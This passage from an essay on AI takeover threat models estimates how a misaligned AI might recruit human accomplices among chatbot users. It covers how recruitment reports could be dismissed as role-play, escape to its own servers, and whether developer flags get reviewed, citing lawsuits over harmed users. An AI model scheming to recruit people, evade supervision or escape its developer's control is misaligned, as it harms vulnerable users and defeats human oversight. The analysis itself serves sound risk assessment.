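With an average of 1.2 such people, the chance of at least one is about 70%. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, who would therefore be hard but not impossible to find. For errands that anybody could do, the middle column matters more.

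The AI would also have to work out who these people are. Suppose it could recognise 90% of the 1,200 from their conversations but also wrongly picked out one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would have 1,080 real prospects and roughly 120,000 false ones, so more than 99 out of 100 people it approached would be the wrong ones. If one in 100 of these wrong people reported it, its developer would receive about 1,200 reports.

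Two things could make recruiting easier for the AI. Some people identify themselves as possible recruits, as Chail did when he told Sarai on his fourth day with the app that he was an assassin. The developer might also dismiss reports of recruitment attempts, because users often ask chatbots to play trapped or rebellious machines, and a screenshot of one asking for help would look like more role-play.

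A more basic problem is that a service with 1.2 billion users is supervised by its developer. Its conversations run on the developer's computers, which normally keep records, and the developer can change or withdraw the model. The copy that talks to one user usually has no information about the others, so even a model that tried to organise its followers would have trouble. An AI that had escaped to its own servers would be free of this supervision but would begin with no users. It would have to write to strangers or launch its own service, for which it would probably need an intermediary. Hackenburg and colleagues add that platforms' identity checks already limit whom an AI can reach, and they expect these checks to become stricter.

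Supervision works only if somebody acts on the warnings. BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot* reports that the complaint alleges Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times and no person ever reviewed his conversations. In the stalking case, the woman says that OpenAI failed to act on at least three warnings from her and on an internal flag about her former partner. Neither allegation has much independent support, but a company could do better at moderate cost. If one user in 10,000 triggered a flag each week, producing 120,000 flags, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take 10,000 hours a week, or the work of about 250 full-time staff. Records that nobody had reviewed would still help investigators once a scheme came to light.

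The people in these cases would also have made poor accomplices. Minutes before he surrendered, Chail sent his sister and about thirty other people a video announcing his plan. Gavalas was going through a divorce and facing a domestic violence charge, and TIME reports that he missed several court dates. Futurism's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years* describes how John Jacquez, who is suing OpenAI, had managed a serious mental illness for years before conversations with ChatGPT allegedly sent him back to hospital. People in a crisis attract the attention of relatives, doctors and the police, which could expose a secret scheme, and their intentions can change within hours.

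None of these cases involves a steady believer with a job in a sensitive place, who would be far more useful to an AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who quietly copied a file for an AI he admired would be unlikely to end up in a lawsuit or a trial.
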